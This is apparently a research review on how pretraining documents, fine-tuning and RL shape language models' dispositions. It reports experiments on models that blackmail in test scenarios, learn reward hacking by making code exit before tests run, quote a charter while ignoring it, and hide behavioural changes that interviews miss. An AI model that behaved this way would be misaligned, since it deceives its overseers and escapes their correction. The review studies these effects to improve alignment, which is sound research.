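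In one study, researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AI systems that behave well. After brief chat training, the best mix lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers then ran RL on several versions of a smaller model, and the versions trained on constitution documents stayed ahead of the baseline throughout. This shows that the documents add something to safety training, but it is only a mild test of whether their effect lasts, because the RL rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction as the documents.

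Other formats were sometimes more efficient than documents. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 85 million tokens of dilemmas that closely resembled the test, with carefully reasoned answers, and misalignment fell to about 1%. They got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. When they skipped the step that rewrote the answers to fit the constitution, the misalignment rate was 19%.

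Model Spec Midtraining, a method from Li and colleagues (2026), uses documents to steer what a model learns from later examples. As Jose and Stastny describe it, the documents can link two normally unrelated traits, such as a taste for certain cheeses and pro-American values. Training the model on one trait then brings out the other.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found much less durability. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on roughly 2,500 documents that associate helpful AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content. Part of that gap may come from quantity, because the documents supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh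 list survival through ordinary fine-tuning among their contributions, but also report that the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, even though that stage used a quarter of the original learning rate.

The largest test with realistic post-training is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). It used 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, or about 340 million tokens, on a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy trained on the aligned documents, one on the misaligned ones and one on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

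On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On five of seven chat tests, the aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores, and each set did better on one of the other two. Models trained on either set behaved at least as well as the one trained on neither. On tests of the models as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on either set makes misalignment more salient to a model, and that this matters more than which action the documents show.

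These results conflict less than they seem to. The aligned documents clearly did better than the misaligned ones on only one chat test, a blackmail scenario from the same source as Kutasov and colleagues' main test. Anthropic's documents also describe a named character and its reasons, while OpenAI's show many AI systems making a choice. Finally, Anthropic's later training supported the values in its documents, while OpenAI's later training was unrelated to the values in its own.

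### What 164 contrary examples can do

In most of these studies, the later training either supports the implanted value or is unrelated to it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* also includes training that contradicts it. In its main task, a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. It can follow a charter, whose rules favour crews with fewer recent jobs and don't mention price, or pick the cheapest crews. The researchers trained a 110-billion-parameter model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow one of these policies. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies give the same answer.

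On test cases where the two policies disagree, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite policy cut these rates to 13% and 46%. The paper gives two figures for the size of the contrary data, 45,000 and 80,000 tokens. By either figure, the documents contained thousands of times as much text.

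The selection model predicts roughly this, because the prior determines the choice when examples are ambiguous, but a few clear examples can outweigh it. The share of contrary examples is also close to the 1% or less that was usually enough in Warstadt and colleagues' experiments. Profit choices fell less, perhaps because ordinary pretraining already favours picking the cheapest option.

However, the contrary examples had the advantage of coming last and sharing the test's format. In ordinary conversation, the model explained the charter, endorsed it and said it preferred following rules to making money, about as often as before. The examples changed how the model did the task but not the values it stated, so interviewing the model would not have revealed the override.

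Documents were also a weak substitute for missing examples. This time every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but the examples covered only five of its seven clauses. In GLM-4.5-Air, midtraining on the documents raised compliance with the other two clauses by 34 percentage points, to 53%. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the gain was only 11 points, to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those clauses without showing anyone applying them. In a second setting, an invented programming language, models used the rules missing from the fine-tuning examples less and less as fine-tuning went on.

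The effect also depended on the post-training method. In a Gemma 4 model, the charter documents raised the share of choices that followed the charter by 34 percentage points over a control after SFT on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after RL, when the model answered without written reasoning. When the RL-trained model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. These figures come mostly from single training runs, but the same sensitivity to contrary data appeared across several models and document amounts.

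### Adding an association and overriding one

Jose and Stastny have a more ambitious aim. They ask whether documents can change what a model learns from later training that the developer doesn't control. Their test case is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in unrelated ways, presumably because pretraining has linked cheating with bad character. Telling the model during RL that cheating is acceptable, a form of inoculation prompting, prevents this wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny tried to deliver the same message before RL, through documents.

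Researchers generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, set in a world where developers welcome reward hacks because the hacks expose flaws in tests. One is an imaginary *Scientific American* essay from 2035 on how the field came to embrace reward hacking. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these and an equal number of web documents, using low-rank updates. By the usual measures, the model adopted the belief. It approved of reward hacking more than the original model did on all eleven belief tests, including one in which a second model argued against it.

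The models then went through 24 steps of RL on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that only cheating could pass them. By the end, models in the runs that Jose and Stastny compare cheated nearly every time. Jose and Stastny's misalignment score averages ten measures, including a blackmail scenario that the document-trained model already failed about 90% of the time before RL. The table excludes that scenario to separate the effect of RL from the effect of the documents.

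| Model | Before RL | After learning to cheat | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The documents were meant to prevent the rise in misalignment, but the rise was four times as large with them. When RL used the same problems with the loopholes closed, the document-trained model reached only 0.334, so most of the rise came from learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny ran four or five RL runs per condition. On the full score, every document-trained model that learned to cheat was more misaligned than every ordinary model that did. The two inoculation prompts worked on the original model, but one worked unreliably on the document-trained model, even though that prompt repeated the documents' message.

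A comparison set of about 19,000 documents (59 million tokens) linked reward hacking to a preference for consequentialist answers, which judge actions by their results. The original Llama has no such link, and learning to cheat didn't change its ethical reasoning. Once Llama had been trained on the documents, learning to cheat made it significantly more consequentialist, as intended. Adding this association took fewer than a third as many tokens as the other set contained.

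Jose and Stastny conclude that documents at this scale can add an association but can't reliably override one. Under the selection model, overriding might be harder because each successful cheat during RL is evidence about what kind of assistant the model is. The inoculating documents had to make cheating equally likely from a good assistant and a bad one, which means changing how the model interprets evidence as well as what it expects at the start.

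The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link they were supposed to break, between cheating and misalignment. This is plausible because text arguing against a fear has to keep mentioning it. The *Scientific American* essay repeatedly mentions the old view of reward hacking as a threat, so cheating and misalignment appear together throughout. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites work by Mayne and colleagues in which models failed to learn negations in their training documents.

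The contrast between adding and overriding rests on one example of each, and the examples also differ in other ways. One tested whether a trait appears after RL, while the other tested whether a whole family of traits stays away. The link between cheating and bad character may also be unusually strong in pretraining text. The inoculating documents add an association between cheating and helpfulness as well as opposing an existing one. A fairer comparison would try to break several existing links of different strengths. Hu, Wright and colleagues had already found, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, that documents discussing reward hacking without demonstrating it could make a model do it more or less often. So documents can change how often a model cheats, even if they don't control what else it learns from cheating.

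### Whether more documents would help

Jose and Stastny used 200 million tokens, which is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, and they name scale as their biggest limitation. They didn't test a larger corpus, but they tried one mix with about 11,000 of the 56,000 synthetic documents and another with about 1,500. Misalignment was slightly higher in both than with the full set. They measured it only before RL, so their experiments don't show how the amount of text affects what the model learns from cheating.

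Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on more constitution documents tended to behave better, and they expect the trend to continue. But their smaller document sets weren't random samples of the larger ones, so differences in content may explain part of the trend. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in RL that encourages cheating.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tested the widest range of document text, from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, and updated all the weights during midtraining. Even large increases in document text changed behaviour less than small changes in the fine-tuning examples did. With 1 billion tokens, five times Jose and Stastny's amount, fine-tuning data containing 2% contrary examples still made the model abandon the charter as following it meant giving up more. Tice and colleagues' models usually reached their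 final misalignment rates early in midtraining, which suggests that adding more text may have diminishing returns.

This suggests that repeating the same kind of document more often won't make a value robust to contrary examples. It is weaker evidence about overriding an association. Testing that would require varying the number of inoculating documents over a wide range and running the same RL on each resulting model.

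### What a model saw last

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, show that late pretraining data can matter even when it leaves no visible effect after SFT. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a single source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. They then gave all six copies the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal.

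After SFT, the copies scored within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Lu and colleagues then ran DPO on 60,000 pairs chosen for helpfulness, which made all the copies refuse fewer harmful requests. The first two columns of figures in the table show this drop for two of the copies. The last two columns come from an extra experiment in which models saw safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders.

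| Test of harmful requests | Web text only | Safety text only | Safety, then web | Web, then safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 44.2 | 25.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 50.7 | 34.8 |

Safety text protected refusals much better when it came at the end of pretraining. Text about norms and AI policy gave no consistent protection, although it contained more refusal language than the safety text, so the model wasn't simply copying stock phrases. The result also held under RL. Two copies of the model learned to compute greatest common divisors equally well, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the copy that finished pretraining on web text and by 6.1 points in the copy that finished on safety text.

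Two models that behave alike after SFT may therefore respond differently to further training, much as Bruijns and colleagues found with their invented profiles. But the experiment measures how well pretraining protects refusals that SFT taught, so it doesn't directly measure how long a pretrained disposition lasts. The protection was also indiscriminate, since the safety-text model refused harmless requests more often too.

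The effect faded as the final window became a smaller share of training. The same 500 million tokens reduced the average drop by 9.1 points when they were about 1% of earlier training, by 3.0 at 0.1%, and by about 0.5 at 0.0125%, where the starting model had already seen 4 trillion tokens. The 3.0 figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across runs. Midtraining often exceeds 1% of pretraining, so a window of that size is realistic, but one made up entirely of safety text is not. The fading also doesn't establish a minimum share that applies in general, since Jose and Stastny's documents had a large effect, though not the intended one, and would be only 0.02% of a trillion-token corpus.

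### Documents before or after post-training

Jose and Stastny trained a finished chat model, as Wang and Slocum and their colleagues did, so their results might partly reflect bad timing. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, offer a cheap way to test this, which they call grafting. They train the base model on the documents, record the change in its weights, and add that change to the finished model:

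grafted model = base model + change from documents + change from post-training

They compared this with training the finished model directly, using documents about AI systems with odd habits, such as promoting themselves. The documents mention invented companies and people. A well-behaved model would believe in those but remain sceptical about other invented names. The table gives averages over four habits for Llama-3.3-70B, on scales from 0 to 100.

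| Measure | Original model | Finished model trained directly | Grafted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the documents' invented names | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Gap in belief between real names and other invented ones | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Decisiveness of preferences | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| Strength of the described habit | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |

Both methods implanted the beliefs, but training the finished model did far more unintended damage. A smaller Qwen model trained that way put the chance that Harry Potter is real at 55%, compared with 25% after grafting and 1% originally. Using the full series of Olmo 3 checkpoints, Nutter and colleagues found that training on the documents avoided most of the damage only when it was done before any post-training. Grafting also reduced the damage in a 284-billion-parameter model.

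On this evidence, timing could explain some of the odd behaviour in studies that train finished models, including the high blackmail rate that Jose and Stastny saw before any RL. But Jose and Stastny, like Slocum and colleagues, tagged each document, which removes much of the confusion about what is real, so both groups' models were probably less damaged than those in the table. Grafting also weakened the habit itself in Llama, so early documents aren't better on every measure.

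Grafting can't settle the dispute about durability because it adds the two weight changes separately, so post-training can't undo what the documents taught. Testing durability still requires training on the documents first and running post-training afterwards. Nutter and colleagues did this once, and the resulting model was closer to the grafted model than to the directly trained one. General abilities were similar.

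## Comparing existing models to find which stage a trait comes from

Researchers know which training stage a disposition came from if they planted it, but most traits of released models weren't planted, so researchers have to infer their origin from comparisons. They can give two pretrained models the same fine-tuning, leave out a stage, or test the checkpoints saved between stages. Researchers have attributed most of what they found to pretraining in some of these studies and to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in others.

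### Swapping fine-tuning data between models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement that psychologists first described in people. In the framing effect, for example, a treatment with a "90% survival rate" seems better than one with a "10% mortality rate". They started from two open pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each model's developers had fine-tuned it on a different public dataset. OLMo's was Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and T5's was Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

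Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each dataset, which they call cross-tuning. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the starting values of the trained weights. To reduce compute, they used low-rank updates and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2.

Each test compares a neutral prompt with one containing something that shouldn't affect the answer. In the anchoring test, both prompts ask the model to choose an allocation level, but one first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the average answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The tests cover 32 biases, so each model gets a list of 32 scores.

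They then grouped the models by pretrained model or by fine-tuning data and measured how well each grouping separated the lists. Their main measure, the silhouette score, is 1 for perfectly separated groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap completely.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Mean distance within groups | Mean distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
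| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Two groups chosen by an algorithm | 0.104 | 1.203 | 1.334 |

Grouping by pretrained model worked as well as letting an algorithm look for the groups, and only these two groupings had statistically significant silhouette scores. When Itzhak and colleagues used 6,000 scores for individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, the silhouette scores were significant for grouping by both pretrained model (0.066) and fine-tuning data (0.034).

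Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of fine-tuning data, but the groups overlapped heavily. Models built from the same pretrained model were only 11% closer to each other than to the rest, and models fine-tuned on the same data were only 4% closer. Random variation probably accounts for some of the overlap. Even when averaged over seeds, the scores correlated only moderately with those of the developers' own fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

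A pretrained tendency can be invisible before fine-tuning, as happened with belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, neither pretrained model had a measurable bias, with scores of 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. The developers' fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. After cross-tuning, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models positive ones, so the direction of the bias depended mainly on the pretrained model, even though the bias appeared only after fine-tuning.

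Low-rank training on a reduced dataset might make pretraining look more influential than it is, because it limits how much the models can change. To check this, Itzhak and colleagues tested versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations. These versions again grouped best by the pretrained model they came from. This makes low-rank training a less likely explanation, although the researchers did not control the training recipes.

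A larger problem is that OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining text, so a trait shared by all the T5 models could come from any of the three. The study also tests ordinary fine-tuning data, not data designed to correct cognitive biases, so it can't show how much targeted data it would take to override a bias.

The same kind of inheritance may affect RL. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open reward models, which score answers during RL, and found that their values differed according to the pretrained model they were built from. A developer who uses RL to remove one model's disposition could therefore introduce another model's disposition through the scores.

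### Confidence before and after fine-tuning

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) avoided the architecture problem by varying only the pretraining data. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, then gave them all the same SFT. On 20 benchmarks, they measured accuracy and confidence, the average probability a model assigns to its chosen answer. They then calculated how strongly the differences among the nine models before SFT correlated with those after it.

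Confidence patterns persisted through SFT better in the small models, where the average correlation was about 0.7, than in the larger ones, where it was about 0.4. For commonsense questions, the correlation was 0.87 in the small models and 0.40 in the larger ones, and for science questions it was 0.82 and 0.49. The correlation for accuracy rose with size, from about 0.5 in the small models to 0.6 in the larger ones. On this evidence, SFT reorganises confidence more in larger models. But there were only two sizes, the larger models were also pretrained on four times as much text, and nine models give an imprecise correlation for any single benchmark.

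Natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, was an exception, with a confidence correlation of only 0.21 in the small models. Pretraining on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational content, instead of the more general RefinedWeb raised accuracy on these tasks by 5.0 percentage points in the small model but lowered it by 4.4 in the larger one. SFT weakened both effects without changing their direction. The reversal between model sizes is therefore a reason for caution in predicting a large model's behaviour from a small one, not a case of SFT overriding pretraining.

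Fan and colleagues also checked whether models were more confident on the benchmarks where they were more accurate. For science, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was about 0.8 both before and after SFT. For commonsense, it was about −0.1 at both stages, so SFT didn't fix the poor calibration from pretraining.

The correlations between stages measure whether differences between models persist, but not how much SFT changes each model, which limits what they can show about where a trait comes from. If SFT raised the confidence of all nine models by the same large amount, the correlation would be 1.

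### Leaving out the stages after SFT

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal Google DeepMind report from June 2026, compares production Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. To make these versions, the researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on the Gemini SFT mixture. The production models had also gone through later stages such as RL.

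The tests covered unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, choices in alignment dilemmas, and signs that a model knew it was being tested. In another test, the models had to speed up a program and could cheat the script that timed it. The researchers also graded responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. They were surprised to find the two versions "remarkably similar" across the tests, and they named no trait that differed. They don't extend the claim to other model families or to future Gemini models, and they warn that many of the problems flagged in the responses to user prompts are probably false alarms.

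One reader asked how the models behaved after pretraining alone, which the report doesn't cover. Without that baseline, the similarity shows that later stages added little, but not how much of the behavior came from pretraining rather than SFT. Another reader suggested that Google's safety RL may be weak, in which case the result applies only to Google's training recipe. They also pointed out that the alignment tests might miss the properties that RL changes.

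A third reader asked whether "SFT" included training on another model's outputs. This matters because that other model may have gone through RL, in which case SFT could pass on dispositions that RL had created. Leaving out the student model's own RL would then make little difference.

### Why deleting the examples often fails

Even when a trait comes from SFT, deleting the training examples that show it often fails to remove it. Google DeepMind's follow-up report, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, investigates why by examining three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT: blackmail in a test scenario, doubt that the year is 2026, and distress when a user keeps saying that its answers are wrong.

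The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, using answers from different models. The blackmail and the doubts about the date persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when the researchers used the dataset's original answers, which came from two other companies' models. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same each time, so the difference came from the answers.

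Swapping a small share of the answers was enough to produce or remove each trait. For 540 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for these and Olmo's for the rest produced the blackmail, and the reverse removed it. The same swap for 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date produced or removed doubts about the date. But deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

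Google DeepMind leaves open whether the remaining data contains milder versions of the trait or implies a whole persona that has it. Either would fit the selection model described earlier, in which deleting an example only removes some evidence for a trait, while a contrary example is evidence against it. A third possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data such as number sequences. This is unlikely here because Anthropic demonstrated it with a teacher and a student that started from the same model, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights.

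Distress followed a different pattern. It fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, but hardly depended on which model had written the answers. The pretrained Olmo also showed much less distress than Gemini after training on the same data, which suggests that pretraining contributes to this trait. A single model's traits can therefore have different origins.

In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) reproduced the main result with models that anyone can download. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in almost every run of one version of the scenario. The student, an already chat-trained Nemotron model with 120 billion parameters, blackmailed in 4.7% of runs before training and 25.8% after training on 20,000 Gemma answers. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts barely changed the rate (26.2%), but replacing their answers with those of a model that rarely blackmailed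 lowered it to 8.7%. Transfer also depended on the student, as almost no blackmail transferred when Conmy trained a smaller pretrained Qwen model on the Gemma answers.

In another test, Conmy trained a small Llama model on about 20,000 answers from a Qwen model that often repeats Chinese state positions. Only four of the prompts concerned sensitive topics about China. Even after Conmy removed those, the Llama model denied about 35% of documented facts about such topics, compared with 1% before training. Adding 660 relevant questions with honest answers, about 3% of the training mix, reduced the denial rate to about 5%. Adding the same questions with Qwen's answers instead raised it to 48%. However, the trait came from the same fine-tuning run, not from pretraining.

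### Following values from one checkpoint to the next

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that SFT data can set a model's opinions in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned four pretrained Llama and Qwen models on either WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, and another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

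Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca raised that share by only 1 point but raised the share of supportive answers by 15. These shifts match the answers in the datasets. In samples related to the test topics, 72% of WildChat's answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive, though both datasets are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions.

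Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on standard datasets changes these stances very little, because the better and worse answers usually differ in style rather than opinion. That seems somewhat too strong, since two of the three methods they tested raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points. They also didn't try to measure how much of the final stance came from pretraining.

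In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) found larger effects of preference training. They tested successive checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model and found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. A longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, describes the test as 43,960 questions that each set two of 265 values against each other. RL changed the resulting value rankings least, probably because Olmo's RL used only tasks with checkable answers. A small effect of RL may therefore reflect what a developer chose to reward, which is also one of the objections to the Gemini result.

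The rankings partly reflect how readily a model refuses requests, since refusing counts as strong support for many safety-related values. The researchers wrote a second version of the test to avoid this, but the values still tended to rise and fall together. The results are better evidence of a general shift towards or away from caution than of changes in many separate values.

Political opinions change less between training stages. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested Olmo 3 checkpoints on 239 policy statements, collecting 2,160 answers to each. The base model already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions in all eight policy areas, though more weakly. Across these areas, the base model's positions correlated at 0.91 with those in its midtraining data, and the SFT model's positions correlated at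 0.96 with those in its SFT data.

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in Olmo's pretraining data and by 6.3 to 1 in its SFT data. Because both datasets lean left, the study can't show whether pretraining settles a model's politics, or which stage would have more influence if the two leaned in opposite directions. Ceron and colleagues also note that their correlations don't establish cause, and with only eight policy areas the estimates are imprecise.

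A model's internal representations may persist even when its stated values change. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions in seven model families. The base models already had separate internal directions for five kinds of moral concern. Post-training changed these directions selectively, in ways that varied between families.

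### Why both answers can be right

"Pretraining explains more" and "SFT explains more" sound like opposite conclusions, but they often refer to different comparisons. Suppose two pretrained models, A and B, go along with a user's factual mistakes at the following rates:

| Training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 80% | 60% |
| With SFT dataset 1 | 30% | 10% |
| With SFT dataset 2 | 35% | 15% |
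| With SFT dataset 1, then RL | 31% | 11% |

Changing the pretrained model shifts the result by 20 percentage points, while changing the SFT dataset shifts it by only 5, so pretraining explains more here, as it did when Itzhak and colleagues made the same comparison. But SFT itself lowers the rate by 45 or 50 points in both models, and RL then changes it by 1 point. A researcher who compared only the last row with the SFT-only models, as Google DeepMind did, would also be right to conclude that the behaviour was already in place after SFT.

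Swapping SFT datasets had a modest effect on cognitive biases in Itzhak and colleagues' study but a large effect on political stances in Bhatia and colleagues' study. The most likely reason is that WildChat and Alpaca contain many answers that take or avoid a position on political questions, whereas ordinary instruction data rarely shows how to respond to an irrelevant anchor. SFT can therefore largely determine one trait while another still comes mostly from pretraining.

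The effects in the table are also additive, but real effects may not be. For example, the belief bias in OLMo and T5 appeared only after fine-tuning, but its direction depended on the pretrained model. Asking what percentage of such a trait comes from each stage makes as little sense as asking what percentage of a rectangle's area comes from its length.

Even when pretraining contributes a lot to a trait, overriding it may not take much data. In the table, pretraining accounts for the whole difference between the two models after identical SFT, yet that SFT removed most of the behaviour from both. To find out how much data an override takes, researchers have to vary the amount of contrary data and measure how the trait changes.

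## How fast pretrained behaviour is forgotten

Few studies vary the amount of contrary data aimed at one disposition, but many measure a closely related effect called catastrophic forgetting. When a neural network learns a new task, it tends to lose what it learned earlier, often quickly and severely. According to a review, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) first demonstrated this in simple networks, where even a little training on new data was enough to cause it. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because people forget much less in comparable situations.

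Most of this research treats forgetting as damage, but a developer who wants to remove a pretrained disposition is trying to cause some forgetting. The same experiments therefore also show how much later training it takes to outweigh earlier training. The main difference is that researchers studying forgetting usually measure how much worse a model has become at predicting pretraining text or answering benchmark questions, while those studying overrides test whether one behaviour has changed.

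### Pretraining as an amount of fine-tuning data

An early attempt to put pretraining and fine-tuning on one scale came from OpenAI. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models on Python code from scratch and others on English text first. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much extra Python a model of the same size without pretraining would have needed to predict Python equally well. They called this amount the effective data transferred:

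D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, and N is the number of non-embedding parameters. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. The formula holds only when fine-tuning data is scarce.

In the paper's example, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and pretraining helped as much as about 1,000 times that much Python data. The fitted formula gives 140 million characters, or about 475 times the fine-tuning data, so it is off by a factor of about two here. With 3 million characters of fine-tuning data, the formula gives only 72 times.

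Pretraining can even hurt performance. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this effect ossification, because pretraining seems to set the weights in a way that later training can't fully undo. This resembles the hardened prior that the counting model predicts, but the evidence is limited. The effect appeared in small models, with training settings chosen for other purposes, and the researchers didn't check whether better settings would remove it. The pretrained models also learned Python, but slightly less well.

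The coefficients don't carry over to other kinds of data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024) fitted a related formula to several datasets and found that the usefulness of pretraining varied widely between them.

### A formula for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the loss of old behaviour directly. They fine-tuned models of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on 12 kinds of text, such as emails and scientific papers. They also varied the amount of new text, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and the share of replay, which is earlier training data mixed into a later stage. In each of the 1,500 runs, they took the model at the point where it best predicted held-out text of the new kind and measured its loss on pretraining text:

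L = L₀ + A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

L₀ is the loss on pretraining text before fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of replay. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. For scientific papers, α is 0.74, β is 0.30, A is 1,523, B is 544 and E is 0.06.

For the smallest model, fine-tuned on 30 million tokens of papers without replay, D^β is about 175 and N^α is about 430,000, so the middle term is 1,523 × 175 / 430,000, or 0.62. Adding E gives a rise in loss of 0.68, which means that the model typically gives the correct next token about half the probability it did before. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

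| Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens | Replay | Rise in loss | Typical probability of the correct token, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 300,000 | None | 0.22 | 81% |
| 41 million | 30 million | None | 0.68 | 51% |
| 41 million | 30 million | 1% | 0.22 | 81% |
| 1.27 billion | 30 million | None | 0.11 | 90% |
| 1.27 billion | 30 million | 1% | 0.07 | 93% |

In the smallest model, 1% of replay offsets a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data. Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% is enough to prevent forgetting and that it barely impairs learning of the new text. The first claim is a little too strong as a general rule, because by their coefficients, 1% of replay divides the middle term by about 28 for mathematics problems but only 4 for scientific papers and 2 for Wikipedia. Still, the amounts are tiny. In one run, the model had trained on only about 600,000 tokens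 of replay when it reached its best point.

Such a small amount of replay probably works because most fine-tuning text leaves out most of what the model learned in pretraining rather than contradicting it, so a few pretraining examples are enough to stop the weights from drifting. Nothing in this experiment suggests that 1% replay would cancel the effect of fine-tuning examples that do contradict a disposition.

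The constant E is about 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text, even when the fine-tuning set is tiny and the model is very large. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ends at a very low rate, and fine-tuning at a higher one undoes some of the benefit of that low rate, even if the model trains only on pretraining text. In the largest model, this effect accounts for more than half of the rise in loss, so much of what the formula counts as forgetting there does not come from the new data.

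Forgetting also seems to depend on the number of distinct examples, not only on the number of training steps. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Olmo 3 7B on worked reasoning. For the same number of updates, repeating 200 examples many times lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, less than a single pass over a larger set did.

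### What an average loss can hide

A rise in average loss is a poor measure of how much any one disposition has changed. Suppose that one token in 100,000 of pretraining text shows a character going along with someone's factual mistake. If fine-tuning lowers the model's probability for those tokens from 90% to 1%, their loss rises by 4.5, but the average over all text rises by only 0.000045. That is about a thousandth of the constant E in the formula above, so even a complete override would be too small to notice in the average. Conversely, a model can get much worse at predicting French or computer code, which raises average loss, without changing how it treats a mistaken user.

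Many overrides also don't change a model's loss on pretraining text. A model can learn to correct users in a chat and still write a convincing flatterer in a novel, so its loss on novels would rightly stay the same.

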